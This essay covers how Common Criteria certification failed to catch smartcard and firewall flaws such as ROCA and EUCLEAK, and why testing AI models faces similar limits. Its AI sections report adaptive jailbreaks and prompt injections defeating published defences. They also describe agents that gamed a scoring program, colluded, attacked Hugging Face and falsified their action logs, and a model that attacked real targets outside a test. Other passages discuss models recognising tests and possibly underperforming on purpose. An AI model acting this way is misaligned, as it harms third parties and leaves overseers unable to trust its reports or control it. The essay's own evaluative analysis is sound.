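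Twenty-five updates are too few to show how common any of this is, and the researchers chose these examples because they were troubling. According to the notes in the group's code, sec-certs' *Vulnerability analysis*, only about 40 certificates had both a listed flaw and an update. Most vendors of products with listed flaws had therefore published no update. They may have fixed the flaw in a newer, uncertified version, as most vendors do, and left the certificate unchanged.

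Few certificates ended early because of a published vulnerability. The study found 43 that had been valid for less than a year, which is almost certainly shorter than anyone intended, and only two of those were for products with a listed vulnerability. The official website doesn't give the reason a certificate ended.

### What these figures cannot show

The vulnerability database is incomplete, and for smartcards it is nearly empty. Among all the certified smartcards and chips, the program found only two distinct vulnerabilities, which affected 23 certificates. Chip makers and their customers usually exchange such information privately. The statistics therefore exclude chips, so the correlations don't cover the products on which evaluators spend the most effort.

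The program also treated every part of a product as part of the target of evaluation. This assumption overstates the number of flaws that count against certificates, although it may be close to what buyers expect. In one of the researchers' examples, the certification report for a network camera lists the assumption that "attackers have no chance to connect any malicious devices into the local network". A flaw in the camera's network connection would not contradict that certificate, but it would matter to almost anyone who bought the camera.

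The most serious gap is the lack of a comparison group. Finding out whether certification prevents flaws would require comparing each certified product with an uncertified one of the same type, age, size and popularity. Without that comparison, the 3,114 vulnerabilities could have occurred whether the scheme prevents most serious flaws or hardly any.

### Parts that many certified products share

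A bank card usually consists of a chip from one company, an operating system from another, and a payment program on top. Each layer can have its own certificate, and the laboratory that evaluates an upper layer relies on the results for the layers below. This saves money, but a flaw in a popular chip can affect every product built on it.

In *Chain of trust* (2024), Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues mapped the connections between certified products by searching the documents of 5,394 products for other products' certificate numbers. They found 2,712 references. To distinguish products that use another product from those that replace it, they classified 400 references by hand and trained a program on them. The program was right about 90% of the time.

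About 62% of smartcard products reused parts of another certified product or of its evaluation, compared with 3% of other products. The product with the most dependants was an Infineon chip on which 77 others relied, directly or indirectly. In November 2023, 23% of all valid smartcard certificates depended on just ten products. Products with more dependants also tended to have higher assurance levels, which is somewhat reassuring because it means laboratories had generally examined them more closely.

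The researchers then estimated how far a flaw would spread. In the smaller groups of connected products, which they could check by hand, about 70% of the group would probably inherit a serious flaw in its most widely used member. They left out the largest group, of 707 products, because it was too big to check. A product doesn't always inherit a flaw from its chip, because it may not use the faulty function.

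Later work by the same group updates these figures. *sec-certs*, a presentation by Matyas and Svenda (2026), reports 5,780 products and 3,007 references, with 16% of active smartcards using the top ten products, down from 23%. Card makers may now use a wider range of chips, or the data may have changed. *Revisiting the analysis of references among Common Criteria certified products* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2025) states that at least 10% of the "whole ecosystem" relies on about a dozen components. The 2024 figures behind a similar statement were shares of smartcards, so the 10% figure probably should not be extended to firewalls or operating systems.

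Relying on parts with old certificates is another problem. German and Dutch rules call for the oldest certificate in a chain of certificates to be reassessed every 18 months, because attacks improve. Only 1% of Dutch certificates relied on an older part when they were issued, compared with 23% of German ones. Some reassessments may have been done but not published.

The 2024 study also describes four certificates that were archived together after someone discovered a vulnerability. The vendors reused old evaluation results to get new certificates quickly. Janovsky and colleagues observed some cases in which vendors had narrowed a certificate's scope to exclude the vulnerable part instead of repairing it. This can be the only honest option when a chip already in use can't be updated, but the card's owner still has the vulnerable part.

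### Attacks on firewalls and VPN gateways

A VPN gateway lets employees reach an office network from outside through an encrypted connection. It has to accept traffic from the internet, so attackers anywhere can probe it. A successful attack counts against a certificate only if the certificate covered both the version attacked and the function the attackers used.

NIAP's *Validation Report Cisco ASA 9.20 on Firepower 4100 and 9300 Security Appliances* (2025), from the American scheme, describes a laboratory's tests of Cisco's software against the collaborative profile for network devices and two added modules, one for firewalls and one for VPN gateways. The certificate therefore covers the appliance's end of the encrypted connections but not the program on the employee's laptop. An attack on the VPN service would contradict the certificate only if it worked on release 9.20, the version tested.

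For real attacks, the answer is usually less clear. In June 2025 attackers began to exploit a flaw in NetScaler, a gateway made by Citrix, according to a report linked in the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-5777* (2025). Malformed input made the device return pieces of its own memory. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the European Union's institutions, repeated Citrix's severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Its list of affected products included the "NDcPP" edition, which has the same name as the network-device profile. Owners of that edition had to install build 13.1-37.235. They soon had to install build 13.1-37.241 to fix a second flaw that attackers were also exploiting, according to Citrix's *NetScaler ADC and NetScaler Gateway Security Bulletin for CVE-2025-7775, CVE-2025-7776 and CVE-2025-8424*.

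Attackers could break the edition that Citrix made for customers who need certified equipment, but the vulnerable builds may not have been certified, because a certificate applies to one exact build and an edition goes through many. The attacked function may also have been outside the certificate. The first flaw worked only if the owner had set the device up as a VPN gateway or a login server. The edition's name refers to the basic profile, and a vendor needs the VPN module, as Cisco had, to bring a VPN service into the evaluation. Even if the function was outside the certificate, a flaw that reveals a device's memory can also reveal secrets belonging to its certified functions.

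Palo Alto Networks' firewalls were attacked both before and after a certification. In spring 2024 the company gave a flaw in its VPN feature its highest severity score, 10 out of 10 (*CVE-2024-3400 PAN-OS*). The flaw let an attacker run programs on the firewall with full control, as the Japanese supplier Hitachi Solutions told its customers that May in *GlobalProtectにおける OSコマンドインジェクションの脆弱性(CVE-2024-3400)について* (2024). It affected some early builds of version 11.1. The laboratory Leidos finished evaluating version 11.1 that September, according to the National Information Assurance Partnership. This attack is not evidence against the certificate, because the flaw had been public for months by then and the evaluators, who have to search public sources, should have tested a repaired build.

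On 18 November 2024, two months after the evaluation ended, another flaw in the same software became public. Anyone who could reach the firewall's management page could become its administrator without logging in, according to CIRCL's *PAN-OS*, an entry in a Luxembourg-based vulnerability database. Palo Alto Networks advised customers to let only trusted internal addresses reach the page, which greatly reduces the risk. If the certified build contained this flaw, the evaluators missed a way around the administrator login, one of the basic functions that laboratories test on network devices.

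Intruder's *CVE-2026-0300* (2026) describes a more recent flaw in the login portal of the same firewalls. The flaw was added to a list of exploited vulnerabilities on 6 May 2026, with a deadline of 9 May for action. The advice was to restrict the portal or switch it off until the vendor released a fix. No certification body could have completed a review in those three days, whether or not a certificate covered the portal.

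### ROCA

With security chips, it is easier to tell whether the attacked function was certified, because their purpose is to protect keys. Laboratories usually test these chips at AVA_VAN.5, the level that assumes the most capable attacker.

In 2017 researchers including Petr Svenda and Vashek Matyas, who later worked on sec-certs, published ROCA, an attack on RSA keys that Infineon's chips generated with a library called RSALib. An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret primes, and its security depends on nobody being able to work out the primes from that product. RSALib chose primes that followed a pattern, which left few enough candidates for an attacker to find the primes of many keys.

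The attacker needed only the public key, which people share so that others can check their signatures, and did not need physical access to the chip. Matyas and Svenda estimate that more than a billion devices were affected.

Estonia's identity cards, which citizens used to sign documents and vote online, were among the vulnerable products. On 20 June 2017, an Austrian health-service provider sent a warning to all EU member states, but the Estonian government learned only in early September, shortly before local elections, that its cards were affected. Janovsky and colleagues reconstructed why the warning had not been enough. The warning named two card products and the company that had assembled them, but not Infineon. The certificates for those products led to two Infineon chips, and more than a hundred other certificates referred to the same chips. None of these certificates covered Estonia's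 card, which used a different Infineon chip with the same library. To identify the card as vulnerable, an official would have had to realise that the library was at fault and then search for every certified chip that contained version 1.02.013.

The certificates thus contained the information Estonia needed, but in a form that hardly anyone could use in time. The public vulnerability record was little help either, because it listed mainly laptops and omitted most of the affected smartcards.

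There is little public record of what certification bodies did next. One later certificate is hard to explain without more information. The *EUCLEAK* slides (Roche, 2024) describe the Feitian A22, a smartcard that received an EAL5+ certificate in 2018. It used version 1.02.013 of Infineon's library, the version that ROCA had broken the year before. The evaluators may have excluded RSA key generation or required a safer method, and a card that generates no RSA keys would not be at risk from ROCA. However, the library also had another flaw that nobody had found yet.

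### TPM-Fail and Minerva

The next three attacks, like that undiscovered flaw, concern a different way of signing, called ECDSA. The chip holds a private key *d*. For each signature it picks a new secret number *k* and publishes two values, *r* and *s*, where

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *r* × *d*) mod *N*.

Here *h* is the digest of the signed message, *N* is a fixed public number, and *k*⁻¹ is the inverse of *k*, the number that gives 1 when multiplied by *k* modulo *N*. Everyone who checks the signature knows *r*, *s*, *h* and *N*. If an attacker also learns *k*, a little rearranging gives the private key:

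*d* = (*s* × *k* − *h*) × *r*⁻¹ mod *N*.

A chip must therefore hide *k* as carefully as *d*, even though it uses each *k* only once. Partial information about many values of *k* can also be enough to recover *d*.

In 2019 two teams independently found chips whose signing time varied slightly with *k*, the secret random number used in each signature. By timing many signatures and combining the results, they could calculate the private key. One team, Daniel Moghimi and colleagues, attacked trusted platform modules (TPMs), which are chips that store a computer's keys, and called their attack TPM-Fail. One of the TPMs they attacked, made by STMicroelectronics, had both a Common Criteria certificate and a FIPS 140-2 validation. Software on the computer can request and time the signatures, so an attacker doesn't need to open the case.

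Jan Jancar and colleagues at Masaryk University found the same kind of leak, which they named Minerva, in a certified smartcard, the Athena IDProtect, and in several software libraries. The card's chip had its own certified library with two sets of functions for these calculations. One was secure, and the other was fast but had no protection against side channels. The library's documentation stated this clearly, but the card's programmers had probably used the fast set by mistake.

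If so, the evaluation behind each of the two certificates could look correct on its own. The chip offered a safe function, and its documents explained the difference. The error arose where one company's product used another's, and the laboratory that evaluated the finished card should have caught it. A test would also reveal this kind of error, since anyone with the card could time its signatures.

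The discoverers of these flaws listed few affected certificates, and Janovsky and colleagues used their database to look for more.

| Attack | Certificates identified at first | What the sec-certs search added |
|---|---|---|
| ROCA | 32, by searching for the library's version number | 119 that refer to 16 directly affected ones |
| TPM-Fail | 1 | 6 in total with vulnerable firmware versions |
| Minerva | 2 | 32 that refer to the vulnerable library |
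| Titan | 11 | 15 that refer to the vulnerable library |

Many of the added products may not be vulnerable, because a card can contain a faulty library without using the faulty function. The comparison also overstates how well the tool works, since the researchers already knew what to look for. Even so, it suggests that for years nobody outside the industry had a full list of the certified products at risk.

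### Titan

In 2021 the French company NinjaLab extracted a private key from Google's Titan, a small device that people plug into a computer to prove their identity when they sign in. The flaw was in the ECDSA library of the device's NXP chip. When the chip computed a signature, its electromagnetic radiation revealed information about *k*, the secret random number used for that signature. To record the radiation, an attacker had to get hold of the device, open it and place a probe close to the chip.

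NinjaLab's researchers thought it would be very hard to attack an unfamiliar security chip directly, so they looked for an easier product that was likely to contain the same code. German and Dutch certification reports, which are public so that buyers can check them, helped them find a programmable NXP smartcard on which they could run their own tests. They developed the attack on that card and then used it on the Titan. After it had worked on both, they spent half a day to a day searching by hand for the certificates of similar products.

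The affected family of NXP chips was old. Roche, one of the researchers, dates its last certification to 2015, about six years before the attack. The attack doesn't show that the evaluators did poor work by the standards of the time, but the devices were still in use.

### EUCLEAK

Thomas Roche next studied Infineon's chips, which were the most common in such sign-in devices, and in September 2024 published an attack called EUCLEAK. It worked on the YubiKey 5, probably the most widely used of these devices. NinjaLab reported that the flaw affected every known version of Infineon's cryptographic library and had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 evaluations at the highest level of vulnerability analysis.

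To sign, the chip has to calculate *k*⁻¹. Infineon's library did this with the extended Euclidean algorithm, a method of repeated division whose steps take longer for some numbers than for others. The designers knew that this could be dangerous, so the library first disguised *k* by multiplying it by a random number *m*:

*k*′ = *k* × *m* mod *N*.

It then inverted *k*′ and removed the disguise afterwards. An attacker who timed the steps would learn only *k*′. But *m* was 32 bits long, and Roche found that it was always odd, which left about 2.1 billion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. Each value of *m* gives one candidate for *k* and therefore one for the private key, which the attacker can check against the public key. If *m* had been as long as *k*, trying every value would have been infeasible.

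Working out *k*′ from the radiation was the hard part. Roche practised on the Feitian A22, because it let him load his own programs. Infineon's library used the same algorithm to invert *s* when checking somebody else's signature. Since *s* is public, Roche could compare the recordings with numbers he already knew. His first attempt to recover a key failed, and he succeeded only after reconstructing the details of Infineon's division method. He then made 200 recordings of a YubiKey and chose six suitable ones. The attack worked on five of them, and one would have been enough. Recording takes a few minutes with the device, and the calculation takes between an hour and a day.

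Roche's slides list four families of affected chips, with 41, 19, 16 and 1 certification reports, 77 in total. If each evaluation had had an independent 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all 77 would miss it would have been only 2%. So either the chance of finding it was much lower, or the evaluations weren't independent. They certainly overlapped. The German scheme allows a laboratory to reuse results when it certifies a new version of a chip, and most of the reports concern successive versions of the same few designs. If the first laboratory decided that the disguise was sufficient, later ones may have had little reason to check it again, so the 77 evaluations of one library may amount to only a few separate searches.

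It is also possible that some evaluators noticed the uneven timing and judged that nobody could exploit it. Roche nearly concluded the same after his first attempt.

### Infineon's patch

Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, stopped using Infineon's library before the attack became public. Devices with firmware 5.7, released on 6 May 2024, use a library Yubico wrote itself. Infineon had a patch, but as far as NinjaLab knew, it had not yet passed a Common Criteria evaluation in September, so card makers could not use it without giving up the certificate.

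The certification bodies reacted within weeks. By late October 2024, Roche listed updated certificates for four types of chip, three issued by Germany's BSI and one by the Dutch scheme. Infineon had new versions of the library for three of the four chip families. It had none for the oldest and largest family, which accounts for 41 of the 77 certification reports and includes the YubiKey's chip. It also had no new firmware for its TPMs.

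A 2026 certificate shows how hard it still is for outsiders to follow what happened. BSI's *Certification Report EUCC-3087-2026-04-0004* (2026) covers a group of Infineon chips at AVA_VAN.5 until April 2031. Customers can order the chips with library version 3.05.002, which Roche lists as the repaired version for this family, or with 3.03.003 or 3.04.001, which Roche lists as vulnerable. The certificate covers ECDSA signatures with all three versions, and the laboratory reported that no attack within the "high" range had succeeded.

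The explanation may be a workaround in the new manuals that Infineon issued for all three versions in November 2025, such as an extra disguise for *k* that the card's own software has to add. BSI requires programmers to follow every security instruction in these manuals. But customers receive them under restricted access, and the certification report doesn't mention EUCLEAK, so the public documents and Roche's slides don't show whether a new passport with version 3.03.003 is safe. If the protection does depend on a workaround, the safety of each product depends on whether its programmers applied it. The Athena card was probably vulnerable because its programmers hadn't followed an instruction of this kind.

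### How much the chip attacks count against certification

Defenders of chip certification have a reasonable case. The Titan and EUCLEAK attacks require an attacker to take the device, open it, and have expensive equipment and rare skills. To avoid alarming the owner, the attacker would also have to reassemble the device and return it. NinjaLab itself advises people to keep using affected YubiKeys, because the main threat to most users is phishing, in which a fake website tricks them into giving away a password. A vulnerable key still protects against phishing, so using one is safer than using no key.

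The argument that an attack required physical access, skill and equipment defends the product better than the certificate, because AVA_VAN.5 exists for attackers who have all three. A government that buys chips for passports pays for resistance to such attackers because it expects some passports to end up in a laboratory. The need to hold the device is a weak defence when an attack takes only a few minutes of recording and a day of computing. The defence doesn't apply to ROCA, which needed only a public key, and applies only partly to TPM-Fail, which needed only software.

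An uncertified chip might well have done worse. NinjaLab's decision to practise on another product suggests that the certified chips' defences took attackers significant time to overcome, and five well-known attacks in seven years is not many for devices that people use by the billion. But the industry keeps most of its flaws private, so the number of published attacks is a poor measure. Minerva comes closest to a comparison. It found the same timing leak in a certified card and in ordinary software libraries, so the certified product was no better on that one point. A fairer test would give the same team equal time with a certified chip and a similar uncertified one, and compare how long each withstood attack.

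## Why tests of AI models face the same problem

A smartcard chip stays the same while a laboratory tests it, and physicists have measured the laws governing its currents very precisely. AI models also run on chips, but those laws don't help predict which requests a model will refuse or what mistakes it will make.

### No fixed physics

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, contains billions of numbers that determine its answers. Developers don't choose these numbers but use a training program, which gives the model text and tasks and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve the results. If the model then refuses to explain how to make a poison, nobody can look up the rule it followed, because developers didn't write one.

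Engineers who have tested a beam under ten tonnes and under twelve can be confident about how it will behave under eleven. Testers can't make this kind of inference about language models, because small changes in wording can cause large and unpredictable changes in behaviour, as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Attacker Moves Second*. A model may refuse a request in two wordings and grant it in a third. Testers can't try every wording either, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^94 possible 20-word messages.

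Ordinary software also has too many possible inputs to test, but evaluators can compare its code with a specification. A chatbot has no complete specification. The rule "Don't help criminals" doesn't settle whether the model should explain how locks work, and a chemistry teacher and a poisoner may ask the same question. Evaluators often have a second AI model judge the answers, but Nasr and colleagues warn that attackers can fool the judge too.

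Retraining makes old test results hard to reuse. Most of the evidence for a certified firewall still applies after a small patch, but retraining can change all of a model's weights. A developer that retrains a model to write better code has to retest the model's other behaviours to find out which have stayed the same.

### Three sources of adaptation

A Common Criteria evaluation tests a fixed product against attackers who adapt. Attackers also adapt to AI models, by studying their safeguards and looking for ways around them. Training adapts the model to its tests as well, because it reinforces whatever earns a high score, even if the score comes from a flaw in the scoring. A finished model may also behave differently when a request looks like a test. These two effects can make test results misleading even when nobody is trying to deceive the evaluators.

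### Twelve defences

Two kinds of attack on language models are especially common. In a jailbreak, the user words a request so that the model provides something its developer wanted it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or e-mail that the model reads while working for someone else.

Researchers had met the same problem with image classifiers, programs that label pictures. An attacker can alter a picture slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that published defences against this gave a false sense of security. Carlini later worked with Nasr and others, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, to test whether defences for language models had the same weakness.

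Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences. The developers of most of them had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but had tested them with fixed lists of known attacks or with weak automated attacks designed for other purposes. Nasr and colleagues instead used adaptive automated attackers, which used the response to each attempt to choose the next. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

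The researchers tested seven of the defences against both a standard prompt injection and an adaptive attack, using the same tasks. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

| Defence | What it does | Gemini 2.5 Pro, standard attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | 28% | 99% | 47% |
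| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | Filters out suspicious text | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | Filters out suspicious text | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | Filters out suspicious text | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | Filters out suspicious text | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the model's actions | 0% | 89% | 71% |

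The standard attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, but the adaptive attack succeeded against the undefended model three times out of four. An evaluator who used only the standard attack would have given that model a perfect score.

The other five defences did no better. MetaSecAlign is a model trained to ignore injected instructions. Its developers had reported that 2% of attacks succeeded, but the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but the researchers evaded it every time. Adaptive attacks on RPO, Circuit Breakers and StruQ succeeded at least 96% of the time.

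The result also depended on who attacked. In the 29 test cases that both people and the automated attacker tried, at least one person succeeded in every case, while the automated attacker succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the people, since many of them worked on each case and the automated attacker had only one run. Still, it supports James Anderson's 1972 warning that a failed break-in may reflect the attacking team's ability more than the system's security.

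Several of the defences made GPT-5 Mini harder to attack. The researchers expect that an attacker with a larger budget would overcome this, but they didn't test it. PIGuard helped with both models, though it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%. The researchers left out systems that plan all their actions before reading any untrusted text, because injections would fail against them in most of the test cases. Such systems suit fewer tasks, but they don't depend on a model to recognise an attack.

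### What it costs to break a safeguard

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power to test whether a defence could be broken at all. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, also measures how much effort an attack takes. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that experts needed about 40 times as much effort to jailbreak the newer one for certain harmful requests. According to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours.

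In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) gives the times as 10 minutes and seven hours. Davies, who leads the institute's team of attackers, attributes the gain to developers' work on safeguards, because more capable models were hardly any better at resisting attack. Protection also varied by request. Getting help with biological misuse took five hours, but getting help with some other harmful requests took only 10 minutes. Models that anyone can download were 15 times easier to break than those that developers run on their own computers.

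The institute nevertheless found weaknesses in every system it tested, and the 40-fold improvement would not change the score in the Common Criteria's points table. The table gives no points for time to an attack that takes a day or less. An attack by an expert with public information, easy access and standard equipment would score 7 points whether it took 10 minutes or seven hours. That score is within reach of a basic attacker, so a product with this weakness would fail at every level.

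Results from 2026 are similar. In February, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute's team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. That figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier seven hours, because the requests may have differed. Automation could also reduce the effort needed again, just as AI can make certified firewalls and cards easier to attack.

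### Training that rewards a passing score

Training reinforces whatever raises a model's score, so a model may learn to exploit a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. Nasr and colleagues encountered it while training an automated attacker to make a defended model produce a certain phrase. The attacker found a repetitive trick that raised its score without showing anything about the strength of the defence. The team checked successful attacks by hand to avoid counting such cases.

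A far more serious case occurred at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was running ExploitGym, a test in which AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) try to break into software through a specified flaw. Mistakes in the test made some of the tasks impossible. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what the agents did. They investigated the incident for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, after OpenAI let them examine the records.

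OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they could produce the answers without doing the tasks. But their written reasoning shows they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the answers, although OpenAI had apparently not included such a check. They tried to learn how the scoring worked and to make their results look legitimate. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently mainly to learn more about the scoring.

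The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records the investigators examined contained false entries, all small in scale. In a shorter post with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) describes these entries as easily noticed experiments and adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Even so, this is a new problem for evaluators, since a laboratory that tests a firewall doesn't have to worry that the firewall will edit the laboratory's notes.

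The investigation is strong evidence of what the agents did but weaker evidence that training caused it, because Wijk and colleagues studied one week of activity and did not examine the models' training. The link to training is still plausible, because rewarding agents for high scores also rewards any successful cheating. According to OpenAI's account, which Greenblatt cites, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May.

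There were too many records for three people to read, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. They also disclosed that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators had influenced some decisions about the text. They stood by their conclusions, but their concern resembles that of a laboratory that needs vendors to come back.

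### Models that recognise tests

Volkswagen's engineers programmed diesel cars to clean their exhaust properly only during emissions tests. A language model may learn to tell tests from real use without anyone programming it to, because tests often have a recognisable style.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked the models which was which. Given one record of each kind, the models rated the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that six models' internal calculations, which researchers can examine without asking the model anything, also distinguished the two kinds of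 prompt.

These studies measure whether models can recognise a test, not whether they behave differently when they do. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real conversations, recognises 90% of tests, and behaves perfectly in every test it recognises. Evaluators will see misbehaviour in only 0.1% of their tests. Running ten times as many tests will make that figure more precise, but it will still be ten times too low.

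Evidence is mixed on how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues, who found that models behaved much the same after stating that they were being tested. But it also cites an outside evaluator who declined to assess a model's alignment (whether its behaviour matches what its developers intend) because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

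Anthropic examined the internal calculations of its model Mythos 5.2 during automated audits. In 43% of the records, the model's recognition that it was being tested appeared to have influenced a choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gave almost no estimate of how this recognition changed the model's behaviour. Without one, readers can't tell whether the audits made the model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

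Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. In mid-2026 AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 an exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the internet connection on, and some of the model's usual safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

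*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, without good reason, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5. The researchers advise evaluators to count harmful behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning treats the situation as a simulation.

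Newer models behaved better. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from recognition of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

### Low risk because of limited capabilities

If tests can't establish how a model will behave, a developer can still argue that the model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. This argument is important in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, which covers the models the company had on 15 July. Its section on misalignment begins with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic rated the risk as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

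METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) appeared on 20 October. The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and were not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but did neither.

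A conclusion of this kind becomes outdated as models improve. A Common Criteria evaluation makes assumptions about the capability of people outside the product, but here the possible attacker is the model itself, which its developer is working to make more capable. Each new model can therefore undermine the main reason for the low rating, even if its safeguards and training are no worse. A rating based on strong safeguards might have lasted longer, though evaluators would still have had to check whether those safeguards could contain a more capable model.

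The conclusion may also stop being true sooner than past experience suggests. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier pace. At that rate, a safety margin that would once have lasted a year lasts about six months. Readers can't fully check METR's estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

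METR's review came three months after the date the risk report covers, and by 12 November Anthropic had released Mythos 5.2. Firewall certificates also fall behind the current product, which usually has more features than the certified version. But when a capability assessment falls behind, the current model is a more capable possible attacker than the one assessed.

Even the July models may have been closer to the limit than the rating suggested. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which separately examined the risk that AI will speed up AI research, agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic itself lists as limitations that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow and that models might recognise tests more often than the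 company believes. A model that recognises a test of its capabilities could deliberately do badly.

### Errors that random sampling measures well

Many AI failures don't involve an adversary. Suppose a hospital uses a model to summarise doctors' letters, and the model sometimes copies a dose incorrectly. The hospital can estimate the error rate by checking a random sample of 3,000 summaries. If 60 contain an error, the true rate is probably between 1.5% and 2.5%. If none do, the hospital can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, because a higher rate would produce at least one error in more than 95% of such samples.

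Checking a sample of the letters the model handles every day works even though nobody can explain the model's internal calculations, because the sample represents its actual work. The estimate stays useful as long as the letters and the model don't change much and the checkers can recognise an error. The model is also less likely to detect a test, because it receives only its usual letters. Very rare failures still can't be measured this way, because that would take far more samples than anyone can check.

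Training that removes only half the ordinary mistakes in common kinds of letter still helps patients. Nasr and colleagues point out that security can't rely on partial fixes like this, because attackers look for the cases that training missed. The hospital's 3,000 summaries show how often the model gets a dose wrong, but not what it would do with a letter in which an attacker had hidden an instruction to change one.

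## Which lessons hold for certifying AI systems

Standards bodies, governments and researchers are nevertheless designing ways to certify AI systems. Most of their proposals call for inspecting the software around the model, the security of its files or the company that develops it, because evaluators already know how to inspect those. Such certification would not guarantee how the model will behave.

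### Certifying the software around a model

Suppose a company sells an office assistant that uses a language model to read e-mail, draft replies and pay invoices. At the 2026 Common Criteria conference, Seth Nielson of Crimson Vista presented a way to certify such a product at EAL2 under the existing rules. As ICCC's *Strategies for CC Compliance for Systems with LLMs* (2026) describes it, the developer treats the model as an untrusted component and puts predictable programs, called mediators, between it and anything that needs protection. When the model outputs a request to pay an invoice, a mediator could check the account against an approved list and the amount against a limit. The laboratory evaluates the mediators and looks for ways around them.

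The design resembles the reference monitor that James Anderson's panel proposed in 1972, with the model in place of the malicious user. A certificate would be evidence that the assistant can't pay an unlisted account, even if an attacker's e-mail has taken control of the model. It would not cover the assistant summarizing a letter falsely or paying a listed supplier twice. But since the evaluation doesn't depend on the model behaving well, the developer might be able to install a new model without repeating the evaluation, which would remove much of the version lag.

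Randomness is only part of what makes the model itself hard to certify. Nielson calls it the main obstacle in his abstract, because under the Common Criteria the same input is expected to produce the same output. But developers can switch off most of a model's randomness, and the ICCC programme included a talk on certifying random number generators, whose outputs are supposed to be unpredictable. Laboratories can evaluate a generator because a specification sets out the statistical properties its numbers must have, but most of what a chatbot does has no such specification. Nielson's longer-term idea is to add limits on probabilistic outputs to protection profiles. This could work for the hospital's copying errors, which can be measured well with a random sample, but it would not account for an attacker who looks for the worst case.

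In *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (ICCC, 2026), Ilyes Azouani of the French laboratory CLR Labs proposed a protection profile for any product that uses machine learning. Evaluators would run ordinary penetration tests against the assets an AI developer has to protect, instead of trying to fool the model. Those assets presumably include the training data and the model's weights, so a certificate could show that an intruder would struggle to steal or alter them. But a user doesn't need to steal or alter them to talk the model into helping with a crime.

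ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, has been working with laboratories since 2025 on a more general method. ICCC's *French Proposal for Evaluating Products Integrating AI* (2026) describes extensions to the Common Criteria that are not tied to a single use or evaluation level. ANSSI wants international approval for these extensions. ISO lists a similar project, still at an early stage, called ISO/IEC 26160. It would explain how evaluators should apply the existing requirements to AI and would consider new AI security functions.

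### Scoring attacks on image recognition

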